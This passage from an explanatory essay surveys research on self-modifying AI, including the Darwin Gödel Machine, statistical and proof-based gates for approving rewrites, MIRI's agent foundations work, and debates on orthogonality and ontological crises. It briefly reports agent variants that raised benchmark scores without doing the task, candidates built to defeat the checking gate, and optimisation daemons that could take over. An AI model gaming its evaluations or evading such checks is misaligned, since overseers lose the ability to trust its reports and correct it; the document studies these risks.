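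In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes and progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. In another, the system kept only the latest working version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The gains did not come only from fitting the test, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, and still had a large advantage when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer language model.

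Because this design keeps earlier versions in an archive, it avoids much of the need to trust a successor that arises in the theory. A Gödel machine needs certainty about its successor because the successor may overwrite it. Here, if a successor fails its test, its parent is still available. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions that scored below their parents. A controller that acts only on proofs of improvement would have rejected both.

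The method depends on failures doing no lasting harm. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a strict time limit, and a failed attempt at a programming task can be discarded. A controller could also discard failed attempts in a simulated factory, but in a real one, restoring an earlier version of its code would not undo physical damage such as an acid spill.

The agents write their successors, but a separate program, which no agent can edit, decides which ones survive by picking the parents and managing the archive. The program's designers also chose the benchmarks, which measure solved tasks and do not check whether an agent pursues the same aims as its parent. Keeping the language model fixed gives some protection, since the run cannot retrain whatever tendencies the model has, though new code can still direct the model differently.

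Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents, but warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over generations. When they also tried the method on language models' tendency to make things up, some variants raised their scores without doing the task.

Later systems have changed what the loop selects for and what it can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of a whole lineage, meaning an agent and its descendants. If one agent scores 40% and its descendants reach 45%, while another scores 35% and its descendants reach 55%, the second is the better ancestor. Lineage productivity is a rough statistical substitute for the single proof that Schmidhuber wanted to cover all later changes. Other systems, such as Gödel Agent and Hyperagents,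 make the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

### What a test can guarantee

Test scores are noisy. An agent that can solve half of all tasks could easily score 43% or 57% on a sample of 60. If a system makes enough changes, some useless ones will look like improvements by luck.

The Statistical Gödel Machine (2025) accepts a change only if a statistical test shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that the change is an improvement. It also limits the total risk of error over all its changes. For example, if the limit is a 5% chance of ever accepting code that is no better than the old, it can allow a 2.5% risk on the first test, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous risk on each later test, so the total never exceeds 5%.

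The tests then have to get longer, but not by much. Suppose each version scores between 0 and 1 on every simulated day, and the controller accepts new code that beats the old by an average of 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray by chance, the first test needs about 740 days and the tenth about 2,000. Yudkowsky objected to testing because a fixed risk per rewrite adds up to near-certain disaster, but that doesn't happen when the risk shrinks this way. The guarantee covers only what the score measures, and only on days like the simulated ones.

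Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study automatic checks, which they call gates. A gate takes the present program and a candidate, and must always either accept or reject the candidate. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, even when an improvement just means that the new program prints 1 and the old one doesn't.

The proof uses a candidate that runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts it, the candidate prints 0, so it is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate prints 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Adding randomness does not help. If a gate made the right decision at least two thirds of the time on every input, a program could run through all its possible coin flips and take the majority decision. That program would be a perfect gate, which the proof shows cannot exist. Hiding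 the gate's code may stop a particular program from exploiting it, but a candidate that the gate misjudges still exists.

This result concerns the worst case. Either half of the ideal is trivial to achieve alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything never makes a bad change. A gate can achieve both halves if it considers a limited number of candidates and counts only what each does within a time limit. The contrary candidate then fails because it would have to run the gate within that limit. The gate takes longer than that, since it runs candidates for the full limit.

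But such a gate is reliable only for the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites in which that score rises with each rewrite while the true score falls. Suppose the controller must respond correctly to six kinds of alarm, but the test counts only responses that arrive within ten seconds.

| Version | Fast and right | Slow but right | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
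| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First rewrite | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second rewrite | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third rewrite | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each rewrite makes one response faster and gives up another. Selection alone pushes the series away from what the engineers wanted, even though no program in it tries to fool the gate or changes a goal. Testing with a longer time limit would reveal the problem, and Moser and colleagues recommend doing this from time to time. Running the same test on more days would not help, because the gate already measures its own score exactly. Moser and colleagues do not know how fast the true score could fall if the program that proposes changes adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

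Their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, so they leave open what tests and human judgement can achieve together. People may still be unreliable judges of new code.

### Proofs of smaller claims

Amin keeps the proofs but uses them to establish much less. Her design has a system that can change, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that checks the evidence for each change. The proposer may be a language model, and nobody has to trust it, because a small mechanical checker rejects any bad proof it writes.

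Her main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rule for applying functions can itself be changed. The gate requires a proof that each change is a conservative extension, which roughly means that whatever worked before still gives the same result. One proposal lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. Existing expressions keep their meaning, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The proposal comes with a valid proof, and the gate accepts it. Another proposal would double every numerical result. No such proof exists for it, so the gate rejects it before it can take effect.

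The gate's standards can also change, but only through another gate one level up. These levels resemble the levels of trust that logicians use to get around Löb's theorem. The mechanical checker is the part everyone has to trust from the start.

Amin's gate can show that a stated property survives a rewrite, but unlike a benchmark, it doesn't show whether the new version is any better. In the factory, the engineers could require every rewrite to come with a proof that the new code never opens valve 4 when the gauge reads above 90. That rule would hold through any number of rewrites, however clever the planner became. But it would be only one fixed part of the controller's goal, so a successor could satisfy it and still let the acid escape through valve 2.

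Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, any gate that also requires a proof of improvement in a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a candidate is better requires proving that the present program fails. A program can fail by running forever, and no sound proof system can prove this in every case where it is true. Amin avoids the problem by leaving someone else to judge whether a change is an improvement.

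### A faithful model of oneself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the obstacles to self-improvement have a common source. A system cannot certify its successor's reasoning, cannot work out in general which changes would help, and in practice often stops improving after a few rounds. In each case, they say, it lacks a "faithful functional self-model", an explicit internal account of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to its own modifications.

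Zhang, Yuan and Zhang start from John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equal or better ones. The researchers conjecture a similar threshold for self-improvement. To cross it, a program must be able to read its own source code, simulate itself for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and write a modified version. They prove that such programs exist, and that one of them can reach any possible source code through a finite series of modifications.

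That result gives reason to doubt that a self-model will keep an agent's goals in place. If the agent can reach every source code, it can reach versions without a given safety rule. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that the safeguards must be stored where the program can't write to them, and they want people to be able to veto its changes.

Their evidence about language models comes from a review of other researchers' experiments, and it is mixed. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first had some private access to its own workings. Song and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models and found no such advantage in judgements about language. Li and colleagues (2025) reported that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say that current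 models have "quasi-introspection", meaning fragments of self-knowledge that work only in some areas.

The review supports that description better than it supports the threshold. Improvement can stall for other reasons. A model that judges its own work without outside feedback often misses its mistakes, and models trained on their predecessors' output tend to lose variety. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang grant that the loss of variety would affect even a system with a perfect self-model. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for 80 iterations although its agents had little information about themselves beyond their test logs. A good external test seems able to make up for much of an agent's missing self-knowledge, at least for a while.

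A faithful self-model would not solve Vingean reflection either. Even if the controller could simulate its present code exactly, it would still have to judge new code that plans better than it does, over a period far longer than it can simulate. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang require only approximate trust in the successor over the length of the simulation. For a factory that has to run for ten years, most of the risk comes after the simulated period.

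### Successors that people decide to build

AI systems also contribute to their successors by helping with research at the companies that train them. People direct this research, and the company decides whether to build and release the next model, so no AI system needs a proof, or even an opinion, about whether to trust its successor.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

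## Whether the difficulty shows that agency is not yet understood

Engineers can build self-modifying programs without a theory of how such a program should model itself or approve a successor. MIRI's researchers still consider the lack of one a bad sign. They argue that these problems are hard because people do not yet understand what an agent is, and that building powerful agents without that understanding is dangerous.

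### When failure counts as evidence

An unsolved problem supports a hypothesis only if the failure to solve it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let *C* be the hypothesis that researchers are confused about agency, in the sense that they lack some basic concept. Let *N* be the hypothesis that they have the right concepts and the problem just takes a lot of work. The laws of probability then give

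$$\frac{P(C\mid\text{unsolved})}{P(N\mid\text{unsolved})}=\frac{P(C)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(\text{unsolved}\mid C)}{P(\text{unsolved}\mid N)}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose *C* and *N* start out equally likely. If *N* is true, each year of one researcher's work has a 1% chance of solving the problem. If *C* is true, the chance is 0.1%, because someone has to find the missing concept first.

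| Researcher-years without a solution | Chance of this if *N* is true | Chance of this if *C* is true | Resulting probability of *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 99.7% | 51% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 55% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 86% |

Failure to solve these problems after 200 researcher-years is good evidence of confusion about agency, but failure after 20 is almost no evidence, because nobody would expect a solution that soon whether or not researchers were confused.

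By 2016, people had probably spent nearer 20 researcher-years than 200 on these problems. Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed MIRI's work that year, notes that MIRI began full-time technical research only in 2013 and had hired most of its researchers recently. MIRI spent about $2 million a year, and its director, Nate Soares, said that $3–4 million would pay for nine core researchers. Even nine people working for three years would have put in only 27 researcher-years. Logicians had studied self-reference since the 1930s, but most were not trying to describe an agent.

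Holden Karnofsky, who later directed Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, which MIRI (2014) published as a transcript. Yudkowsky had complained that other people's ideas about safe AI were poor. Karnofsky agreed but thought this was weak evidence that academics could not make progress, because outsiders often say foolish things about a subject until it becomes a respectable field.

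The failure to find a good way around Löb's theorem could be evidence of confusion about agency, but the theorem itself could not, because it is true however well anyone understands agency. The way MIRI chose its problems further weakens the inference from difficulty to confusion. Demski and Garrabrant explain that both their list and MIRI's earlier one came from considering which aspects of real-world optimisation seemed most confusing. Such a list would contain confusing problems even if the rest of the subject were well understood.

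### MIRI's argument

Put together from MIRI's 2014 agenda and *Embedded Agency*, the argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who understood agency could at least describe a good agent for a computer with unlimited power.
2. Nobody can do this for an agent that reasons about itself or decides whether to trust a successor.
3. So nobody understands agency yet.
4. If people build a system without this understanding, they cannot rely on it once it starts to change itself.

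Soares and Fallenstein use the history of chess to illustrate the link between understanding and an idealised description. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, but no chess position dictates the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal machine could play, by following every possible move and reply to the end of the game and working backwards. No computer can carry this out, but practical chess programs can be understood as approximations to it. Soares and Fallenstein think that without Shannon's description, people would have struggled to justify confidence in any chess program's shortcuts.

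Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which more computing power makes an agent's choice worse. An agent that knows its own code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* is larger than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let *φ* be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

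1. Suppose *φ* has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of *φ* is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent did not take the $10.
3. So if *φ* is provable, *φ* is true. The agent's formal system can prove this too.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *φ*, and the agent takes the $5.

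An agent that stops searching early misses the proof and takes the $10, while one that searches long enough to find it always takes the $5. Further thought does not correct the mistake.

Demski and Garrabrant do not expect a real robot to leave $10 on the table for this reason, and they say they are not linking their puzzles directly to particular AI failures. They see the puzzles as a sign that people are using "the wrong basic concepts", which work only for an agent outside its world. They also decline to argue at length about whether safe AI requires better ones. Their paper therefore mainly supports the claim that people are confused, and MIRI relies more on Soares and Fallenstein for the claim that this confusion is dangerous.

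### Descriptions that now exist

Researchers can now partly describe an agent that reasons well about itself, given unlimited computing power. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda in 2014, it was fair to say that nobody could. Reflective oracles let an agent consider worlds that contain other agents as powerful as itself, and logical induction lets a reasoner trust its own later beliefs. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) presents both as the kind of result that comes from studying what established fields do not.

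But nobody has one description of agency that covers everything. Reflective AIXI cannot represent an anvil crushing its own computer. A logical inductor has beliefs but does not act. Kosoy's theory covers all three difficulties of naturalized induction, but its agent can never prefer a universe in which some program does not run. Demski's best theorem about an agent trusting its own later actions needs five substantial assumptions.

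These results should change the estimate of how confused researchers are. In the invented example, 20 researcher-years produce a solution with a probability of 18% if *N* is true and 2% if *C* is true. A full solution after so little work would favour *N* by about nine to one, while the lack of one favours *C* by only 1.2 to one. Partial solutions are weaker evidence for *N* than a full one would be. They depended on new ideas, such as an oracle that answers at random and a market price for an unproved theorem, so they fit the view that researchers lacked some concepts in 2014 and have since found a few. They are stronger evidence against the view that the whole idea of an agent is unsound.

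It is also doubtful that understanding an agent requires being able to describe how it would work with unlimited computing power. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, and much of its task is to manage with too little memory and time. Chess does not raise this problem, because the player is not part of the board. Someone might understand the controller thoroughly, including when it should stop planning and look something up, without being able to describe a controller with unlimited computing power.

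Soares uses the idealisation more modestly. He imagines trying to design a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and looks for obstacles that remain. This is a sensible way to find gaps in understanding, since those obstacles are not due only to a shortage of hardware. But it can miss problems that arise only when hardware is limited.

### Is the trouble with agency or with proof?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who was affiliated with MIRI, has a different explanation for the difficulty. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that AI became successful when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. He argues that logical certainty takes so much computation that it prevents intelligent behaviour, and that the certainty is an illusion anyway. If the controller proves something about the acid tank from its stored gauge readings, the conclusion is only as certain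 as the assumption that its memory chips have not failed.

Hibbard also argues that an agent can do without the formal systems to which Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply. Our universe can be in only finitely many states, at most about 2 to the power of 10¹²⁴ over the next trillion years by the estimate he uses. In a finite world, a statement about "all" cases is shorthand for a list. If a gauge shows whole numbers from 0 to 100, "valve 4 is safe at every reading" amounts to 101 statements, which someone can check one by one. Every statement about a finite world is decidable this way in principle, and a theory of such a world contains no contradictions.

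This avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem but does not help the controller much, because the controller still cannot check every case in advance. Hibbard accepts that a real agent would have to look for shorter proofs and might not find them. He rightly regards this as a different problem from Gödel's, but the controller still has no general reason to trust proofs it has not seen.

His point about statistical learning has held up well. The programs that now rewrite their own code test each change, as he would have expected. MIRI's researchers deny that their argument assumes future AI will reason by proof. If it did, his point would seriously weaken it. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle was not a big obstacle to AI and would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He valued it because it was a precise example of something nobody knew how to do, and other people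 could work on it. He was puzzled that he had so much trouble explaining this.

Soares gives a reason to think the problem extends beyond logic. He argues that if a system's rules of thumb approximate an ideal method that fails, they will probably not work very well either. Many of these results rely on building something that does the opposite of what a reasoner predicts. This trick works against reasoners of every kind, including the automatic gates that Moser and colleagues studied.

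But an approximation can also be better than the ideal, as Wyeth expects in the game with the heat-sensitive prize box. So a flaw in the ideal is a good reason to check real systems for the same flaw, but weak evidence that they have it.

### Leaving the problem to later systems

Christiano doubts that we need a theory of successors before we can build safe AI. He argues in his essay on Arbital that an agent that shares our values and makes estimates as well as we do can treat a successor's value like any other quantity. Suppose the agent thinks its new code has a 90% chance of scoring 500 and a 10% chance of scoring −2,000. The expected score is 450 − 200 = 250, so the agent keeps its old code, which scores 420. It can be cautious in this way without a special rule about successors.

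Christiano argues that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, because a system that could not handle it would not reason at a human level. He adds that if they want more reliability than human-level reasoning provides, they can delegate the work to a human-level AI, which would be as good as people at engineering reliable systems.

Christiano considers the objection that delegation might come too late. Careful agents might rightly turn down risky rewrites while less careful competitors move ahead, and research done now could save the careful ones time. He guesses that it would not save them much. For example, an agent loses little speed by installing changes in batches. If it waits until it has a 30% improvement ready, it still works at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had by then.

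A more fundamental objection is that people cannot delegate the choice of what counts as good reasoning. Suppose the designers of the first AI leave out some pattern of reasoning that people accept, such as trusting a method because it has worked before. The AI would regard that pattern as a mistake and build successors that also reject it, so the error might be permanent. By contrast, a skilled automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor. Soares and Fallenstein also worry about delegating a task before anyone understands what the task is. People who know probability theory can ask a capable AI for faster approximations to it. People who don't can only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are", and would find it much harder to be sure they had asked for the right thing.

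Christiano replies that an agent trying to make accurate predictions will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. People did not start out with the laws of logic either. They argued about them and kept what worked, using brains that natural selection had produced without any logic.

This works best when predictions can be checked soon. A bad rule for forecasting the tank level will produce a detectable error within the hour, but a controller with a bad rule for judging ten-year plans may install several successors before the evidence arrives. Errors in goals may never show up this way, because a changed goal does not lead to false predictions. In 2013 Yudkowsky remarked that if a cosmic ray made an AI revise its beliefs in the wrong direction, the AI would soon stop working, but if 10% of its utility function changed, the other 90% would provide no obvious way to detect the change.

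Christiano assumes that the first agent shares our values. Given that assumption, he makes a good case that we don't need a separate theory of how agents can trust their successors. But MIRI's researchers doubt that people can build such an agent without understanding agency better, and his argument does not address that doubt.

### Whether designers need to understand what they build

Soares and Fallenstein admit that engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. They think people might build an AI smarter than humans from poorly understood rules of thumb, but they doubt that anyone could then make it serve human interests, even with extensive testing.

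To show why, they cite a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts that seemed relevant. A more intelligent system could presumably find many more unexpected solutions.

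Yudkowsky gave another example in the 2013 conversation. Suppose an AI's goal is to produce smiles, and at first it can do this only by making people happy. It passes ten thousand tests, and its programmers conclude that its goal is to make people happy. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it no longer needs to make people happy. The tests were accurate, but they covered only situations in which both goals led to the same behavior.

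The others in the conversation were not convinced. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, thought that such a brittle system would fail long before it became dangerous, because the world keeps changing in smaller ways too. He pointed out that no small core of the brain makes decisions alone, so damage to one part does not usually ruin the rest. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would first misunderstand the world in ways that stopped them from working. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but can work without being safe.

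Karnofsky accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he expected them to do it much better once they had an AI to experiment on. Later experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine give his view some support, because researchers looked at what the agents did and saw that some variants raised their scores without doing the task. But those agents were editing small amounts of code in a closed environment. Yudkowsky was concerned about problems that appear only when a system becomes much more capable, and these experiments do not show whether experimenting would reveal them.

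Steinhardt, a critic of MIRI's approach, also made a remark that supports its choice of problems. Yudkowsky had asked for an agent that has its own goals but still lets people shut it down. Steinhardt saw no way to make progress on this without first working out how an AI could reason sensibly about an environment that contains it. An AI that does not know where it is in the world can hardly guarantee that it will leave its own off switch intact. Steinhardt had therefore reached a problem very close to naturalized induction by thinking about an ordinary safety feature.

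### The 2016 review and the end of MIRI's programme

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. To help it decide, four technical advisers (including Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei) and eight outside reviewers assessed work that MIRI had picked as its best from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion especially tentative. It gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment.

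It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One reviewer, however, found Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL4 technically impressive. The advisers largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The review assesses how useful and how fast the research was, so it does not settle whether people understand agency. None of the five pieces of work was mainly about naturalized induction, and only one was about trusting similar reasoners. Logical induction was among the five, but MIRI had not yet written it up and no outside reviewer saw it. If the low estimate of MIRI's output is right, it also undermines MIRI's own inference, because the first row of the table suggests that a problem that has had a few years of a student's attention will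 very likely be unsolved whether or not anyone is confused.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an adviser wrote that there is "a legitimate hole in our understanding" of how to apply proof to self-modifying systems. The adviser doubted that the hole would matter in practice, because an agent that judged its own reliability from experience, as people do, would probably avoid the problem. Soares, who quoted the comment in his reply, agreed with most of this. He also thought both sides expected that, by default, people would lack a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

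A reviewer of another paper noted that a system can miss whole classes of patterns and still be safe, provided it knows how uncertain it is. For example, a controller that cannot tell whether a valve will stick can leave it shut. So gaps in a system's reasoning are not dangerous in themselves, and MIRI needs a further argument that they would lead to harm.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares later offered an argument that does not depend on logic. He compares AI training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants. Human abilities work far outside the conditions that produced them, and people went to the moon. But people did not come to care about having as many descendants as possible, and they invented condoms. He expects an AI's abilities, likewise, to carry over to new conditions better than its good behaviour does, and he calls the pursuit of provable safety guarantees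 "silly". He considers the problem a normal one of mastering a scientific field, and is pessimistic because almost nobody works on what he sees as the hard parts. If he is right about that, the lack of a solution is weak evidence of how confused researchers are.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations programme ended later that year, though Demski and others have continued the work elsewhere. MIRI's judgement was about timing, so it doesn't show whether the obstacle is a missing concept or a shortage of people, since either could make the work too slow.

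## Whether the difficulty counts against agents with fixed, separate goals

MIRI's researchers want to describe an agent with a goal that never changes, a separate model of the world that keeps improving, and a way to rewrite itself without losing the goal. They treat the lack of a theory for such an agent as a gap in human understanding. Some of their readers conclude instead that if every attempt to specify this agent fails, capable agents may not have that structure.

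This would weaken a common worry about AI, that a very capable system might pursue a worthless goal forever. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips.

### An argument about paperclips

An early version of the inference appeared on LessWrong when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. Will Newsome, who had worked at the institute for a year, suspected that a paperclip maximiser would be harder to build than an AI that is friendly to people. Other commenters found this absurd because they thought human values were complicated and paperclips were simple. Newsome answered that paperclips seem simple only to people, since an AI has no built-in concept of shape. Whether something is a paperclip may also depend on its size, its density and whether it can hold paper together. The AI would have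 to keep this concept stable while it learned more and rewrote its own code.

One commenter defined a paperclip as 10 cm of iron wire, 1 mm thick, with three bends in the same direction. Another suggested taking a million paperclips, finding the 10,000 most alike, and using those as the standard. Such definitions exclude many real paperclips, but a maximiser could work with them. Newsome himself thought that an AI that filled the universe with some arbitrary object would be easier to build than a friendly one, as long as the object didn't have to be a paperclip. That removes most of the reassurance his argument offered, since a universe filled with lumps of iron would be no better for people than one filled with paperclips.

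A better test case was the goal of finding a valid proof of some theorem from the axioms of set theory. This goal has no physical content, so no discovery in physics could make it unclear. Another commenter replied that the AI would still have to look after its hardware and decide what to do when it didn't have time to find the proof. Those tasks do require a model of itself and a way to reason under logical uncertainty. They make the goal hard to pursue, but that is no reason to expect the AI to replace it.

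### Weak and strong orthogonality

Newsome's claim conflicts with a strong reading of the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* quotes him as saying that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at solving problems with limited knowledge and resources, so calling a goal such as making paperclips stupid does not refute the thesis.

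Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form holds that for any goal one could feasibly pursue, there is a possible agent of arbitrarily high intelligence that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated. The article supports the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have no special trouble either.

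Formulas like AIXI's support the weak form, since they work for a wide range of goals. But the simplest ones describe agents that cannot modify themselves, which leaves open whether self-modification favours some goals over others. According to Arbital, the best tiling agents of early 2017 needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of *n* symbols took 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, five symbols would take about 4 billion steps and ten would take about 10³⁰⁸. These designs were too slow to be practical, but they all left the choice of utility function free.

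The same page describes a finding that would count against the thesis. If an agent could easily ensure that its successors went on being nice to people, but had special difficulty ensuring that they went on making paperclips, intelligence and goals would not be independent. The Löbian obstacle, however, arises whatever the goal is, so a controller that wanted paperclips would get stuck at the same point as one that wanted happy people. It also does not show that goals drift, since a successor may keep a goal perfectly even if the controller cannot prove that it will.

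Naturalized induction gives the inference more support. Arbital concedes that a time-limited version of AIXI can care only about its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that nobody could easily redesign it to want large diamonds in the outside world. Christiano, who debated the orthogonality thesis with Yudkowsky beneath the article, gave some weight to the possibility that this restriction is general. In a powerful system with limited compute, perhaps only goals about sense data survive, because only those can be adequately supervised when the system retrains its own parts. He thought human values were less likely to survive than a goal like making paperclips, and he noted that most ways for orthogonality to fail would be bad news.

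### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, who had by then left MIRI, made the fullest case against the strong form. She also rejects the opposite extreme, that final goals converge as intelligence grows, which she calls the diagonality thesis. Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents into agreement, and that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and goals that thought does not change.

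Her main example is logical induction, a market in mathematical claims, which she considers one of the best theoretical models of a reasoner with limited computing power. If minds did divide neatly, one might expect this model to have one part that converges to the same answers in every inductor and another that never changes. The prices of provable sentences do converge. The natural candidates for the unchanging part are the prices of sentences that the axioms leave open, because two inductors can settle on different prices for the same sentence, much as two agents can want different things.

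Taylor points out that these prices change too, and that it is hard to know in advance which sentences they belong to. Suppose an inductor prices two such sentences at 70 cents and 50 cents, and a proof then shows that they are equivalent. At least one price has to change, although no proof will ever settle either sentence. The final prices therefore depend on both the starting point and the reasoning that follows.

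To apply this to goals, she imagines adding symbols for utility to the inductor's language. Its judgements about the value of outcomes would then become more consistent over time, like its other judgements. Whether this amounts to a change of goal depends on how completely the axioms define utility. If they define it completely, as in the factory, each fully described outcome has a correct score, and thinking only improves the agent's estimate of it. If they leave utility partly open, thinking helps determine what the agent ends up wanting. Logical induction therefore shows that a reasoner's values need not be separate from its beliefs, but the argument does not apply when a designer can define the goal completely.

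Taylor also points out that MIRI's researchers looked for a Bayesian version of logical inductors for a while without success. In a Bayesian reasoner, all later beliefs follow from the starting probabilities and the evidence, so if such a version existed, designers could perhaps write down those probabilities once and treat them as a fixed component, like a goal. Taylor's view predicts that the search would fail, but we would expect the same result if the problem were merely hard, so the failure is only slight evidence for that view.

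She also argues that different pairings of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two controllers must each choose whether to run the line fast or slowly, and a valve may stick.

| Controller | Chance that the valve sticks | Plan | Utility if it sticks | Utility if it works | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | Fast | −80 | 60 | 25 |
| A | 25% | Slow | 20 | 20 | 20 |
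| B | 50% | Fast | −40 | 90 | 25 |
| B | 50% | Slow | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The controllers have different beliefs about the valve and assign different values to outcomes, but they make the same choice. Taylor argues that values probably depend on intelligence, since beliefs clearly do and a difference in beliefs can be offset by a difference in values, as it is here. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. The argument shows that an observer cannot find the boundary between beliefs and values by watching what an agent does, but an engineer who read the code might still find the probabilities and utilities in separate files.

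She also mentions optimisation daemons. A design that searches through enormous numbers of programs may find one that is itself an agent with its own aims, and that agent may take over. Taylor infers that the simple division into beliefs and goals was the wrong design. But the agent that takes over could have a fixed goal, so daemons are a reason to doubt that the designers' goal will survive, but not a reason to doubt that some goal will.

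Taylor relies mostly on how the logical induction algorithm behaves, and in only one place on something researchers failed to find. None of this depends on Löb's theorem or on the failure to build a tiling agent, although logical induction grew out of research on logical uncertainty, which is relevant to both problems.

### When a goal's concepts change

The part of her case closest to naturalized induction concerns the terms in which an agent states its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the problem. An agent's ontology is its account of what the world contains. If the agent defines its goal in terms of one ontology and then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, in which case the agent has to repair it before it can plan.

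Suppose the controller's first model represents acid as a single substance that is either in the tank or out of it, and the goal subtracts 10,000 points if any gets out. A better model describes molecules, a few of which are always escaping through the vent. The old goal does not specify what "acid outside the tank" means in terms of molecules. If it means even one molecule, every plan incurs the penalty. Running the line fast then scores 500 − 10,000 and running it slowly scores 420 − 10,000, so the controller runs it fast, although it used to reject that plan because of the 1% risk of an overflow. If the phrase means more than a litre of liquid, the controller keeps running the line slowly.

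A goal can also survive a change of ontology and become useless. In a 2014 email to the physicist Max Tegmark, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that values immortal souls and can flawlessly detect them in any model of the world, but finds none in its best models. It might then base most of its actions on very improbable worlds in which hidden souls exist, even though its utility function had stayed the same. Yudkowsky expected designers to need a method by which an AI learns its goals and reattaches them to each new model. He thought this was difficult but possible, since people still know roughly what it means for someone to be happy after discovering that brains are made of neurons.

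Taylor has looked at the problem for some time and doubts that it has a satisfactory solution. Real scientific changes do more than add detail to the old physics, so the states in the new model don't all correspond to states in the old one in a way that preserves the relations between them. She compares such changes to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways, so that the old plan fits only if you distort it. Finding the smallest distortion requires a way of measuring distortion, and she thinks the choice of measure is itself a preference that rationality does not settle. On her account, wanting paperclips makes most sense for an agent of about human intelligence and becomes increasingly unnatural as the agent's physics improves.

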